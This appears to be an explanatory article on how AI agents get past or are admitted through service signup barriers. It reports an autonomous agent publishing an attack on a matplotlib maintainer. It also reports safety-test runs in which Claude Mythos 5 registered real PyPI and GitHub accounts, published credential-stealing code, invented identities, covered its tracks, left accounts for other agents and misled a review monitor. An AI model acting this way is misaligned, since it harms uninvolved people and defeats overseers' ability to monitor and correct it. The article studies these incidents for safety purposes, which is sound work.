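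There seems to be no public test of how often agents follow these rules when they reach a signup page, and the available evidence is mixed. In Roundtable's comparison of detection systems, many agents refused to attempt a puzzle. OpenAI had said that Operator's model checked with the user about CAPTCHAs, but months later, in 2025, ChatGPT agent ticked Cloudflare's checkbox and said it was proving it wasn't a bot. The user may have approved the step, or OpenAI may not count a checkbox as a CAPTCHA. Heinemeier Hansson's agent asked about an email address because it couldn't continue without one, but he doesn't mention it asking about the terms.

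### Mailboxes for agents

When an agent signs up for services through its owner's mailbox, the owner has a record of what it signed up for. But companies now sell mailboxes that belong to the agent alone, and one seller's documentation presents signing up for services as a common use. The agent's software receives the confirmation message and finishes the signup without any person receiving the mail.

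The seller says customers can keep one mailbox for many signups or create a new one each time and delete it afterwards. It tells customers to respect each service's terms but doesn't enforce them. It considers automated signup fine for customers testing their own products, and leaves harder cases to their lawyers.

Email confirmation used to make it likely that later messages would reach somebody, because most people who open a mailbox expect to read it. If the agent's owner deletes the mailbox after signup, nobody receives a warning about a leaked token or a new bill. The service still has a confirmed address on file and can't tell from the signup page that the address was temporary.

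A permanent mailbox checked by software may serve the host better than the sailor's own, because she might overlook a usage notice, whereas the software could act on it within seconds or forward it to her. A business can also give its agent an address at its own domain, which gives the service more information than a free mailbox does. So a service would like to know whether anyone still monitors the address and who is responsible for it, and a single returned code can't show either.

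Services can refuse addresses from particular email providers, as Codeberg did with Field Notes Studio. But this also blocks agents that do honest work, because they use the same providers as any that don't.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent with its own GitHub account published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had no way to find out whose agent it was. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that poor contributions from coding agents had become such a burden that the project required a human in the loop for new code. That person had to show that they understood the change.

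*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model work continuously on its own machine, with long-term memory and reminders. In a post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the agent's GitHub activity continued day and night for 59 hours, and that it published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

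He also called the agent "untraceable". GitHub presumably held a confirmed email address for the account, but Shambaugh could see only a username and a profile.

He publicly asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove the agent was theirs by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. Like an emailed code, a posted key can show that somebody controls the account, but not who that person is.

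Nobody traced the operator, who came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh noted that the operator could publish on the agent's blog, which is evidence of control over it, but he still regarded the operator as unverifiable.

According to the operator, the agent ran on an isolated machine "with its own accounts" to protect the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

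It remains unclear whether the operator or the agent filled in the signup forms. If the operator opened the GitHub account, the signup page worked as intended, because GitHub requires a person to set up a machine account. If the agent opened it, the signup broke that rule. Shambaugh would have had nobody to hold responsible in either case.

Giving the agent separate accounts was a sensible precaution for the operator, because an agent that can't reach its owner's accounts can't damage or leak what is in them. Heinemeier Hansson also kept his agent away from his personal data and logins. But separate accounts removed the most obvious link between the agent and the person running it. An account that named its operator would have been enough for Shambaugh's purposes, even if the agent had no access to anything else belonging to the operator.

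The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologized. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive, and the operator remained anonymous.

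## From April 2026: hosting companies let agents open accounts

### Why hosts want agents as customers

Hosts began letting agents open accounts partly because a blocked agent may take its user's business to a competitor. Chatterjee and colleagues, who raised this risk, add that coding agents work by trial and error. An agent publishes a version, fetches the page to see whether it works, and publishes a correction, so it needs somewhere it can easily put drafts. Companies that run agents were also building their own ways to put a program online, and users had started to expect to do this without an account at an unfamiliar host.

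Agents already made up much of the traffic at some companies that sell to programmers. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna reported in June 2026 that agents sent 70% of the requests for API resources made through the payment company Stripe's command-line tool and accounted for nearly 40% of the traffic to its documentation. These figures need some caution because Banna leads a product that signs agents up for other companies' services and doesn't explain how Stripe recognises an agent.

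### Delegated signup

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare and Stripe launched a form of delegated signup, in which an agent opens an account in the name of a principal whom another service, here Stripe, has already identified. The protocol, which the two companies designed together, is part of Stripe Projects, a tool for setting up hosting, databases and other services from the command line.

Cloudflare (2026) describes the steps. Suppose the sailor has a Stripe account but none at Cloudflare. She installs Stripe's tool, logs in, and asks her agent to put the tide program online at an address that includes the harbour's name. The agent requests a machine-readable catalogue of services and picks Cloudflare's hosting and domain registration. Stripe then attests to her identity by telling Cloudflare which Stripe user the agent is acting for. Cloudflare opens an account for her without showing her a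 signup form and returns an API token, which the agent uses to publish the page.

If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare requires more than Stripe's assurance. It also uses OAuth, a standard that lets someone log in to a service and authorize another program to use her account there without giving it her password. The extra step makes sense because a new account contains nothing to steal, but an existing one may hold all her websites.

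For a paid service, Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, a stand-in for her card that Cloudflare can charge. Neither Cloudflare nor the agent receives the card number. If she hasn't given Stripe a way to pay, the agent asks her to add one.

The sailor still has to log in to Stripe, and Cloudflare requires a person to accept its terms. Stripe is fairly strict about the login. It instructs agents to stop if a browser window opens for authentication and to run nothing more until the user confirms she has signed in. Stripe is less strict about accepting terms, because its tool has an option that accepts a provider's terms without displaying a prompt, and an agent can presumably set that option as easily as a person can.

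Stripe also instructs agents not to send users to a signup page for any service in the catalogue, whereas Field Notes Studio had recommended that a person spend an afternoon opening the accounts first. Stripe still suggests some preparation, with the user logging in, linking her providers and adding a payment method before the agent starts. This takes a few minutes and replaces several signup pages, and the agent doesn't have to interrupt her later.

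### What Stripe's word is worth

Stripe's terms for Projects allow it to pass the user's name, email address, Stripe account identifier and payment token to a provider (Stripe, 2026). Cloudflare's own form takes only an email address and a password, so the host may learn more about the sailor from her agent's signup than if she had filled in the form herself.

This information is only as reliable as Stripe's own checks. Stripe reserves the right to verify a user's identity but doesn't promise to do so every time. According to Stripe's *projects billing*, a user must add a payment method before choosing a paid plan, so an account on a free plan may have no payment method on file. Delegated signup, like an email check, is only as strict as the most lenient company a service relies on. If only Stripe vouches for users, the host has one company to assess. But Cloudflare invites any platform with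 signed-in users to take Stripe's role, and some of those platforms may know very little about their users.

Delegated signup can also make it cheaper to open accounts in bulk. By late November 2026 Stripe listed more than 60 providers. If a usable Stripe account costs an abuser a dollar and he uses it to open accounts at 60 providers, each one costs him less than two cents. But all 60 accounts lead back to the same Stripe user, so he only has to be caught once, instead of separately at each provider. Stripe can cut off his access to Projects at any time, and its terms exclude anyone it has suspended from another of its services.

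Stripe's terms also require users to act as a business, developer or professional, and forbid them from using the providers' services for personal or household purposes. The sailor could call herself a developer, but she wrote the tide program as a hobby, and a page for her and her sailing friends to enjoy seems to fall outside the terms. An agent reading the catalogue would have little reason to mention this.

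Stripe has designed a stricter arrangement for other platforms that want to open accounts for their users. *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* (November 2026) describes a private preview that platforms need Stripe's permission to join. The account owner may have to give their legal name and date of birth and enter a code sent by email. The platform must get fresh approval from an authorized user before it connects a provider, creates a resource or raises a spending limit. For anything paid or destructive, it must also show that user the price and terms and record their approval.

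Stripe tells these platforms never to let a coding agent call the interface directly, and to treat the providers' descriptions as untrusted text that can't choose an account or bypass approval. A careful platform would therefore stop the sailor's agent for approval more often than Stripe's own tool does. Somebody would have to be available to approve each step, which brings back the delay that delegated signup was supposed to remove.

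### Spending caps

An agent that can spend money can make expensive mistakes, such as buying dozens of domains (Cloudflare's example). Stripe therefore limits how much the agent can spend. According to Cloudflare, the default limit is $100 a month per provider.

The words "any one provider" matter. Stripe applies each limit separately, so an agent that signs up with five providers can spend

5 × $100 = $500 a month,

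or $6,000 in a year if nobody looks at the bills. A user who sets a "global" limit of $100 doesn't change this, because that setting is the default for each provider and the providers don't share one budget. To keep five providers within $100 altogether, the sailor could set the global limit to $20. A sixth provider would then add another $20.

The default limit may also vary. Kernel, one of the providers, runs browsers for agents and tells them that the monthly limit is often $50, which would total $250 across five providers. It warns that charges above the limit fail, so an agent should check the limit or ask the developer to raise it before moving to Kernel's $200 plan.

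Users can set a spending limit with one command, in the same tool that the agent uses to sign up for services. Stripe's page on the command doesn't mention any separate approval. If the agent can run the command, it could raise the limit to finish its task. The limit would still stop an agent that signed up for an expensive plan by accident, which is probably the more common problem.

A cap also doesn't prevent harm that costs nothing to carry out. A phishing page, which imitates a bank or another trusted site to collect passwords, fits easily within a free plan.

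### Temporary accounts

Delegated signup doesn't help an agent whose principal has no Stripe account or isn't there to log in. On 19 June 2026 Cloudflare introduced temporary accounts, which require no signup and expire unless a person claims them.

The agent doesn't need to know about temporary accounts in advance. When it tries to publish without credentials, Cloudflare's command-line tool prints a message naming the option to add to the command. The agent runs the command again with that option, and Cloudflare creates an account and returns a token, the address of the live page and a claim link. According to Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026), the page stays up for 60 minutes, during which the agent can test it and publish corrections. To keep the page, the sailor opens the claim link and logs in to Cloudflare or creates an account. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes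 the temporary account and everything in it.

The design moves signup to the end of the job. The sailor can look at her tide page before she decides whether she wants an account with the host, and the agent never has to pretend to be her. Once she claims the account, she is a Cloudflare customer like any other.

She may easily miss the deadline, though. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* says she has to complete the claim within the hour, not merely open the link. If she checks her messages every two hours and the agent publishes at a random moment, she'll see a live link only about half the time. If the agent finishes while she sleeps for eight hours, the chance is one in eight. The agent can publish again under a new account, but only if somebody asks it to or it notices that the page has gone.

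The claim link also works like a password, because anyone who has it can take over the account. If an agent includes the link when it posts its progress in a public chat, a stranger could take over the sailor's page.

A temporary Cloudflare account can hold up to 1,000 files of at most 5 MiB each, one database of up to 100 MB, and ten queues for passing messages between programs. Its programs run only at addresses under workers.dev, Cloudflare's shared domain. That is plenty for a tide page and enough for a small working application with a database.

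To discourage people from creating these accounts in bulk, Cloudflare requires a proof of work, a calculation that uses computing time. The computer starts with a random value and applies a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that can't be predicted without running the function. It then hashes the result and keeps repeating this. Each hash depends on the previous one, so a second processor can't speed up the chain. In Cloudflare's published example, the chain has 8,000 segments of 2,000 hashes each, or 16 million hashes in all. The computer sends back the value at the end of each segment, which presumably lets Cloudflare check a few segments without repeating the whole calculation.

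Unlike a CAPTCHA, the proof of work is meant to let programs through and only requires them to spend computing time. That time seems to cost little. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second would need 16 seconds for one account and about four and a half hours for a thousand. At a rental price of five cents an hour, a thousand accounts would cost about 22 cents, less than the 75 cents that workers typically earned for solving a thousand CAPTCHAs in 2010. So the proof of work can slow an abuser down, but the main defense has to be something else.

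Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can create temporary accounts, and may reject requests that fail further abuse checks. It doesn't publish the limit or describe the checks. Secrecy probably makes them harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well they work.

### A phishing page with an hour to live

Phishing is a problem for temporary accounts because it can succeed quickly. Suppose a message with a link to a fake login page reaches 10,000 people. If a tenth of them open the page within the hour and 1% of those enter a password, the attacker has ten passwords by the time Cloudflare deletes the page.

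The deadline would still reduce the damage. If the same page stayed up for a day and half of the recipients opened it, it would collect fifty. These numbers are invented, but a deadline helps whenever many people read a message hours after it arrives.

Cloudflare could reply that a phisher gains little from a temporary account, since an ordinary free one requires only a password and an email address. A page on an ordinary account can also stay up until somebody reports it. The temporary page can't use a convincing domain of its own. Its address contains the account name, so a replacement published an hour later will normally have a different address, and the links in the original message will no longer work.

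The strongest objection is that victims may take longer than an hour to complain. If a victim reports the page the next morning, the link is already dead. The host has no email address to write to and no customer to suspend, unless it kept records of the network address that made the request. With a permanent account, it could at least look for the same person's other pages.

The risk of abuse depends mostly on the rate limit. Temporary accounts add little to what free hosting already allows if one abuser can create only a few a day. But if he can create hundreds by changing network addresses, Cloudflare's deletion of the accounts after an hour helps him by removing the evidence.

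Even for honest users, the temporary account postpones the question of who is responsible. InfoQ (2026) quotes Ronald Simons, founder of Treenia, who accepts that temporary credentials solve the immediate deployment problem but asks how anyone will establish lasting ownership and accountability for what agents create. Cloudflare's answer is the claim link, which works only if a person uses it.

### Instructions for agents in auth.md

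Cloudflare's two designs work for Cloudflare and the companies in Stripe's catalogue. The login-software company WorkOS proposed auth.md, a method that any service can adopt. NHI Mgmt Group, which follows the management of software identities, dates the announcement to 21 May 2026.

A service that uses auth.md publishes a text file with registration instructions for agents. It also publishes the same information in machine-readable form, including where to send a registration request and which kinds of identity the service accepts. According to WorkOS's *Agent Registration*, an agent finds this information by sending a request to the service. The response points to a public document that names the server that handles logins, and that server's description gives the registration address and a link to the text file.

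The agent's next request depends on who can vouch for its user. WorkOS's *auth.md* distinguishes the agent, the service, and an agent provider that can identify the agent's user. If the sailor has logged in with the company that runs her coding agent, that company can issue an identity assertion, which states whom the agent is acting for. The service checks the assertion and issues a key or token, and she doesn't have to do anything.

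If no provider can vouch for the user, the agent starts a claim and the service has a one-time code sent to her. Once she confirms the code, the account becomes hers. This is the usual confirmation check, except that the agent does the rest of the signup and everyone involved knows it is an agent. WorkOS also lets a service accept anonymous agents that nobody vouches for.

A service's metadata can also include an address where providers can send notice that they have withdrawn an assertion. Unlike an emailed code, this can help long after signup, because a provider that discovers an abusive customer could warn the services that accepted its assertion months earlier. Providers may not do this reliably, because they would be admitting each time that they vouched for the wrong person.

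NHI Mgmt Group observes that auth.md uses existing cryptography but changes whom a service trusts. Each service has to decide which agent providers' assertions to accept. It will probably start with a few large companies, which would leave people who run an agent on their own machine with the slower code-based claim.

A service can publish an *auth.md* file without letting agents register by these methods. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people check whether their details have appeared in a data breach, has an *auth.md* addressed to agents, but it doesn't accept anonymous registration, email claims or identity assertions. It sends agents through OAuth instead. A count of published *auth.md* files would overstate how many services have adopted WorkOS's way of opening accounts.

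### Signed agent requests

An agent's request can carry a cryptographic signature that shows which operator's agent sent it. The main proposal for these signatures, Web Bot Auth, is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Six months before Cloudflare and Stripe launched delegated signup, Amazon added Web Bot Auth to AgentCore Browser, which runs on Amazon's servers for customers' agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) announced a preview in nine regions.

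The operator, here Amazon, has a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, so anyone can check its signatures. When an agent requests a page, AgentCore Browser uses the private key to sign selected parts of the request. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* lists the three pieces of information it adds: the signature, the parts of the request that it covers, and the location of the directory. The website's bot-control software fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so another program can't forge one the way it could copy a browser's name.

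A valid signature shows the website that the request came from AgentCore. The website still applies its own rules and may block or slow down the agent. Amazon leaves the feature off by default.

The signature identifies the agent's operator, but not the customer or what the customer wants. Amazon intends to give customers their own keys once the standard is final, according to AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*. Until then, if the sailor and a spammer both use AgentCore, their agents' signatures identify the same operator. A website that sees abuse from a small share of AgentCore's visitors has to tolerate it, restrict all of them, or find another way to tell them apart. Google faced a similar choice with the phone carriers that abusers favoured.

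Separate keys would let a website block one customer and admit the rest. But a key belongs to a company or developer who may run thousands of agents for other people. The website also can't tell from a signature on a signup request whether the user asked for the account or the agent decided it needed one.

A website can also use signatures to keep agents out of its signup form. In Amazon's example, a supplier's website allows one financial company's agents up to 100 requests a minute but doesn't let them create accounts. An agent that identifies itself might therefore fare worse at a signup page than one that doesn't. Operators will have no reason to sign their agents' requests unless websites treat signed agents better than anonymous ones.

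### Adoption and abuse by December 2026

Stripe Projects had the clearest growth, from 49 providers in June, 16 of them new, to more than 60 by late November. The catalogue includes Supabase and Vercel, which Anon had rated easy for agents, and Twilio, which it had rated among the hardest. It doesn't include GitHub or PyPI. The sailor's agent could use Projects to get hosting, a database and a domain, but she would still have to open the code-sharing accounts herself.

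Neither Stripe nor Cloudflare seems to have published how many accounts agents have opened, and the total can't be inferred from the number of providers. Cloudflare also hasn't said what share of temporary accounts people claim. That share would be useful because an unclaimed account may be a discarded draft, a page whose owner was asleep and didn't claim it, or abuse.

WorkOS's *MCP Night 4 recap* (2026) reports a live demonstration of auth.md with Cloudflare and Firecrawl, a web-search service, but that isn't evidence of regular use. Amazon's signed requests work with the bot-control products of Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN Security and DataDome. The signing standard is still a draft, and websites that use other products may continue to show agents a CAPTCHA.

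Nobody seems to have published counts of phishing pages or other abuse on temporary accounts or accounts opened through Stripe. This is only weak evidence that abuse is rare, because the designs are new and the hosts, which see most of the abuse first, have little reason to publicise it.

Cloudflare treats the problem as unsolved, although it had supported all four designs in some form by November 2026. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, published that month, describes agents acting for millions of people while servers see only intermediaries that hide the user. The table compares the four designs on the four jobs of a signup barrier.

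| Design | Evidence that a person is present | A contact who can be reached | A cost for opening accounts in bulk | Agreement to the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated signup | At the Stripe login, but not necessarily when the account opens | The email address that Stripe passes on | The cost of a Stripe account, spread over many providers | Required from a person, but the tool can skip the prompt |
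| Temporary account | None until someone claims it | None until someone claims it | A short calculation, a rate limit and deletion after an hour | Continuing counts as acceptance |
| auth.md | Only when the user confirms a code | The user or her agent provider; possibly nobody for an anonymous agent | Depends on the provider's checks and the service's limits | Left to the service |
| Signed agent request | None | The operator, but not its customer | None by itself, though a site can limit each operator | None |

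## July to September 2026: agents that registered accounts nobody had approved

The hosts' new signup designs suit an agent whose principal wants the account or wouldn't mind it. In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each discovered that agents in security tests had opened accounts on real public services that nobody had asked for. The agents used these accounts to publish malicious code or to try to get it accepted.

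Earlier tests gave little warning of this because they mostly measured one barrier at a time. *HLL* scored agents on puzzles, and Roundtable counted how often background checks detected them. When GPT-4 persuaded a stranger to solve a CAPTCHA in 2023, a researcher was operating the browser for it. These tests couldn't show what an agent would do if it met several barriers in a row, unsupervised and with many hours to keep trying.

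### A package for a company that didn't exist

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the first case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside firm. In this exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

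The model found instructions in the fictional company's files for new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. If the model published a package under that name, the company's computers would install it and run whatever code it contained. Anthropic considers it plausible, but not certain, that the exercise's designers intended this solution. It would have harmed nobody if the registry had been an imitation inside a sealed network.

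The model registered an account at the real PyPI and published the package, which contained code for stealing login details. Fifteen outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

Anthropic gave no date for the incident, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes. The journalist Hakan (2026) dates it to 18 July in the newsletter *Edition 14*, using PyPI's public records. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began reviewing its old test runs on 23 July and found the case the next day. Going by Hakan's date, Anthropic didn't know for six days that its model had opened an account.

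### Between the mailbox and the upload

Anthropic followed on 9 September with a longer analysis and a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions.

| Actions (approximate) | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish the package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number, and briefly for money |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which outside systems installed |
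| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second package until the session timed out |

The model made its first upload about 1,310 actions after it first tried to get a mailbox, a gap of 70% of the run. The runs in the incidents Anthropic examined involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the actions were evenly spaced, the model took roughly 7 to 24 hours to do what a person can do in minutes. The timeline doesn't label everything between actions 560 and 1395, but Anthropic says the model spent most of the session trying to upload the package.

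CAPTCHAs caused some of the delay. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reports that they stumped the model when it tried to register a PyPI account. It eventually got through, as an agent that keeps trying usually will if the site doesn't limit attempts.

A delay can stop an agent if something else ends the run before the agent finishes. If Anthropic had limited the session to 1,300 actions, the model would have had nothing online when the session ended. But the session was long enough for the model to put something online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular was monitoring it closely enough to intervene.

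### The phone number

TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* wrongly states that creating a PyPI account requires a phone number. According to Anthropic, PyPI required an email address, and an email provider required a phone number.

The mistake matters because it credits PyPI with a barrier it didn't have. The email provider's phone check did block the model, which couldn't find a free number and failed to get money for a paid one. But the model then turned to another email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Whether it could register on PyPI therefore depended on the most lenient email provider that PyPI accepted.

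Charging for phone numbers to discourage abuse can also give a determined agent a reason to look for somebody else's money. A spammer who finds the numbers too expensive can give up, but Mythos 5, which had no money of its own, tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. These attempts were brief and unsuccessful.

### When one account is enough

A service that makes each account more expensive deters people who need a lot of accounts. Suppose an abuser expects to make a total of V from n accounts, and each usable account costs him C. He loses money if

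C > V / n.

Someone who expects to make $500 from 1,000 accounts earns 50 cents from each. If a check raises the cost of signing up to $1 per account, he would lose money, because he would spend $1,000 to make $500. But another person who can make the same $500 with a single account pays $1 and keeps $499. To deter that person, the service would have to make signup cost more than $500, and hardly any honest newcomers would pay that.

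Mythos 5 needed only one PyPI account. It had no money, so the price of a phone number was an obstacle, but many agents now have an allowance. With the default spending limit in Stripe Projects, an agent could in principle pay for about twenty phone codes a month, even at Japanese prices.

It also isn't clear what V means for an agent trying to finish an exercise. A spammer compares costs with income, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the model compared the effort of signing up with the value of the flag. It kept going long after most people would have decided the exercise wasn't worth it.

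One account at a package registry can put code on thousands of computers, so a check that mainly makes bulk signups harder does little to protect the registry from the most harmful uploads.

### A clue in the registration form

At action 81 the model wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration "smells like the REAL internet", one of the few times in the run that it recognised where it was. At the next action it considered whether the site was real. It wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they install, and that this would be "NOT okay", but then it decided it was probably in a simulation.

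Its reasons were poor. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the computers' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

Signup barriers are designed to check the visitor, but here they also gave the model a clue that the site was real. The clue wasn't conclusive, since people who build security exercises often add realistic details. Still, a careful participant would have investigated further before uploading anything, and Anthropic found that the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

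Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the signs, but seldom did so during the task.

The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That share was around 60% until action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the package went online.

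The steep fall came while Mythos 5 was trying one email provider after another. The delays at these barriers don't seem to have made the model reconsider its plan, as a waiting period sometimes does for a person. Anthropic cautions that the model's answers depended on how the researchers phrased the question, so the downward trend is more informative than any single percentage.

When the researchers stopped the run at action 81 and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5%. They asked why it was continuing when it had said it wouldn't if the target were real. It called its first answer a "lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%. Even 5% should have been enough to make it stop, since it risked harming real people to score in an exercise. In similar exchanges elsewhere in the run, the model withdrew its admission 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled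 back its plans only 7% of the time.

### From operational failure to recklessness

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's aims or judgement differ from what its developers want. On this reading, Mythos 5 attacked real systems because its prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet, so it arguably had reason to treat what it found as part of the game. However, Anthropic also said that the lengths the model went to were "short of ideal behavior".

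By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, which the September analysis calls biased reasoning, and it was willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task, which the analysis calls recklessness. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

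The best evidence for the later reading comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. They added hints that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the hints. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have prevented it.

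Anthropic looked for the habit's origin in training, where models often practise on fake websites. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the site was fake. It sometimes guessed card numbers or submitted invented personal details on application forms. The sites were in fact fake, and the behaviour became rarer during training, so Anthropic doesn't claim to have found the cause. But a model that has filled in many fake forms may be quicker to assume that the next one is fake too.

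Anthropic also compared two versions of Mythos 5 before release. It had trained one on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It chose the other because employees found it more usable, and now believes that leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

All this happened in a single run under unusual conditions. The prompt didn't limit where the model could look for the flag, and Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Anthropic says those classifiers would have stopped the run, and that a separate check in its coding product would have denied 66% of the model's actions. For these reasons, we shouldn't expect the sailor's agent to behave like this. But selected partners also use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, so the model runs without them outside tests too.

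A monitor that Anthropic uses to review completed runs flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the rate rose to about 50%. PyPI sees only an agent's actions, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead it in the same way.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. The software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were correct when they concluded that the environment was simulated. The results suggest that the newer models behave better, but they don't show how often any of the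 models would do such things on the real internet.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate these incidents. METR gets access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks, but doesn't seem to have published any findings. For now, most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose own model misbehaved, but the company has published a lightly redacted transcript of the run that is more than a thousand pages long.

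### False identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
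|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says the agent created a GitHub account and tried to win over the project's maintainer. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities, and used them to press for approval of the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

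GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions broke its terms. The extra accounts were useful because open-source projects rely partly on people vouching for each other's work. An account that proposes code looks more trustworthy when others support it, and the maintainer can't easily see that the accounts all belong to one agent.

This attack needed more than one account, but far fewer than a spammer needs. If five accounts had been enough for a job worth $500, signup would have had to cost more than $100 per account to make it unprofitable.

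The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used those accounts, so they didn't have to pass GitHub's signup page themselves.

Because of this reuse, the runs in the table weren't fully independent, since one agent could change what the next one found. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so nine runs out of 43 doesn't mean that Mythos 5 independently chose to attack real people nine times. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models may be smaller than it looks.

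The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

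The Record, a news site, reports that the agent in the AISI case relied mainly on deceiving people, whereas the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were technical attacks. The deception METR had previously documented targeted automated graders. As in the matplotlib case, a volunteer had to deal with an agent that had got past the signup page.

AISI accepts some of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. But in others, the agent attacked real targets even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also says it can't be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

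### Telling an agent that a site is real

Both cases raise the possibility that a plain notice would stop some agents that a puzzle doesn't. Anthropic tested one in its reruns of the PyPI case by adding a line to the output of one of the model's commands, stating that the host was on the live public internet and not a replica. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

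This effect is much larger than that of hints such as genuine certificate details. Mythos 5 could explain away a hint more easily than a direct statement.

In another of the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the reruns, it continued to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that proved the business was real left the rate at about 67%. A banner from the company's system saying that access wasn't permitted cut it to about 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A prohibition from the person running the exercise cut it to zero.

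A site operator who wanted to deter both models would therefore state that the site is live and that automated visitors don't have permission. GitHub and PyPI already prohibit automated signup in their terms, but an agent that fills in the form without opening the terms won't see that. A sentence beside the form would be hard to miss and would hardly inconvenience honest visitors.

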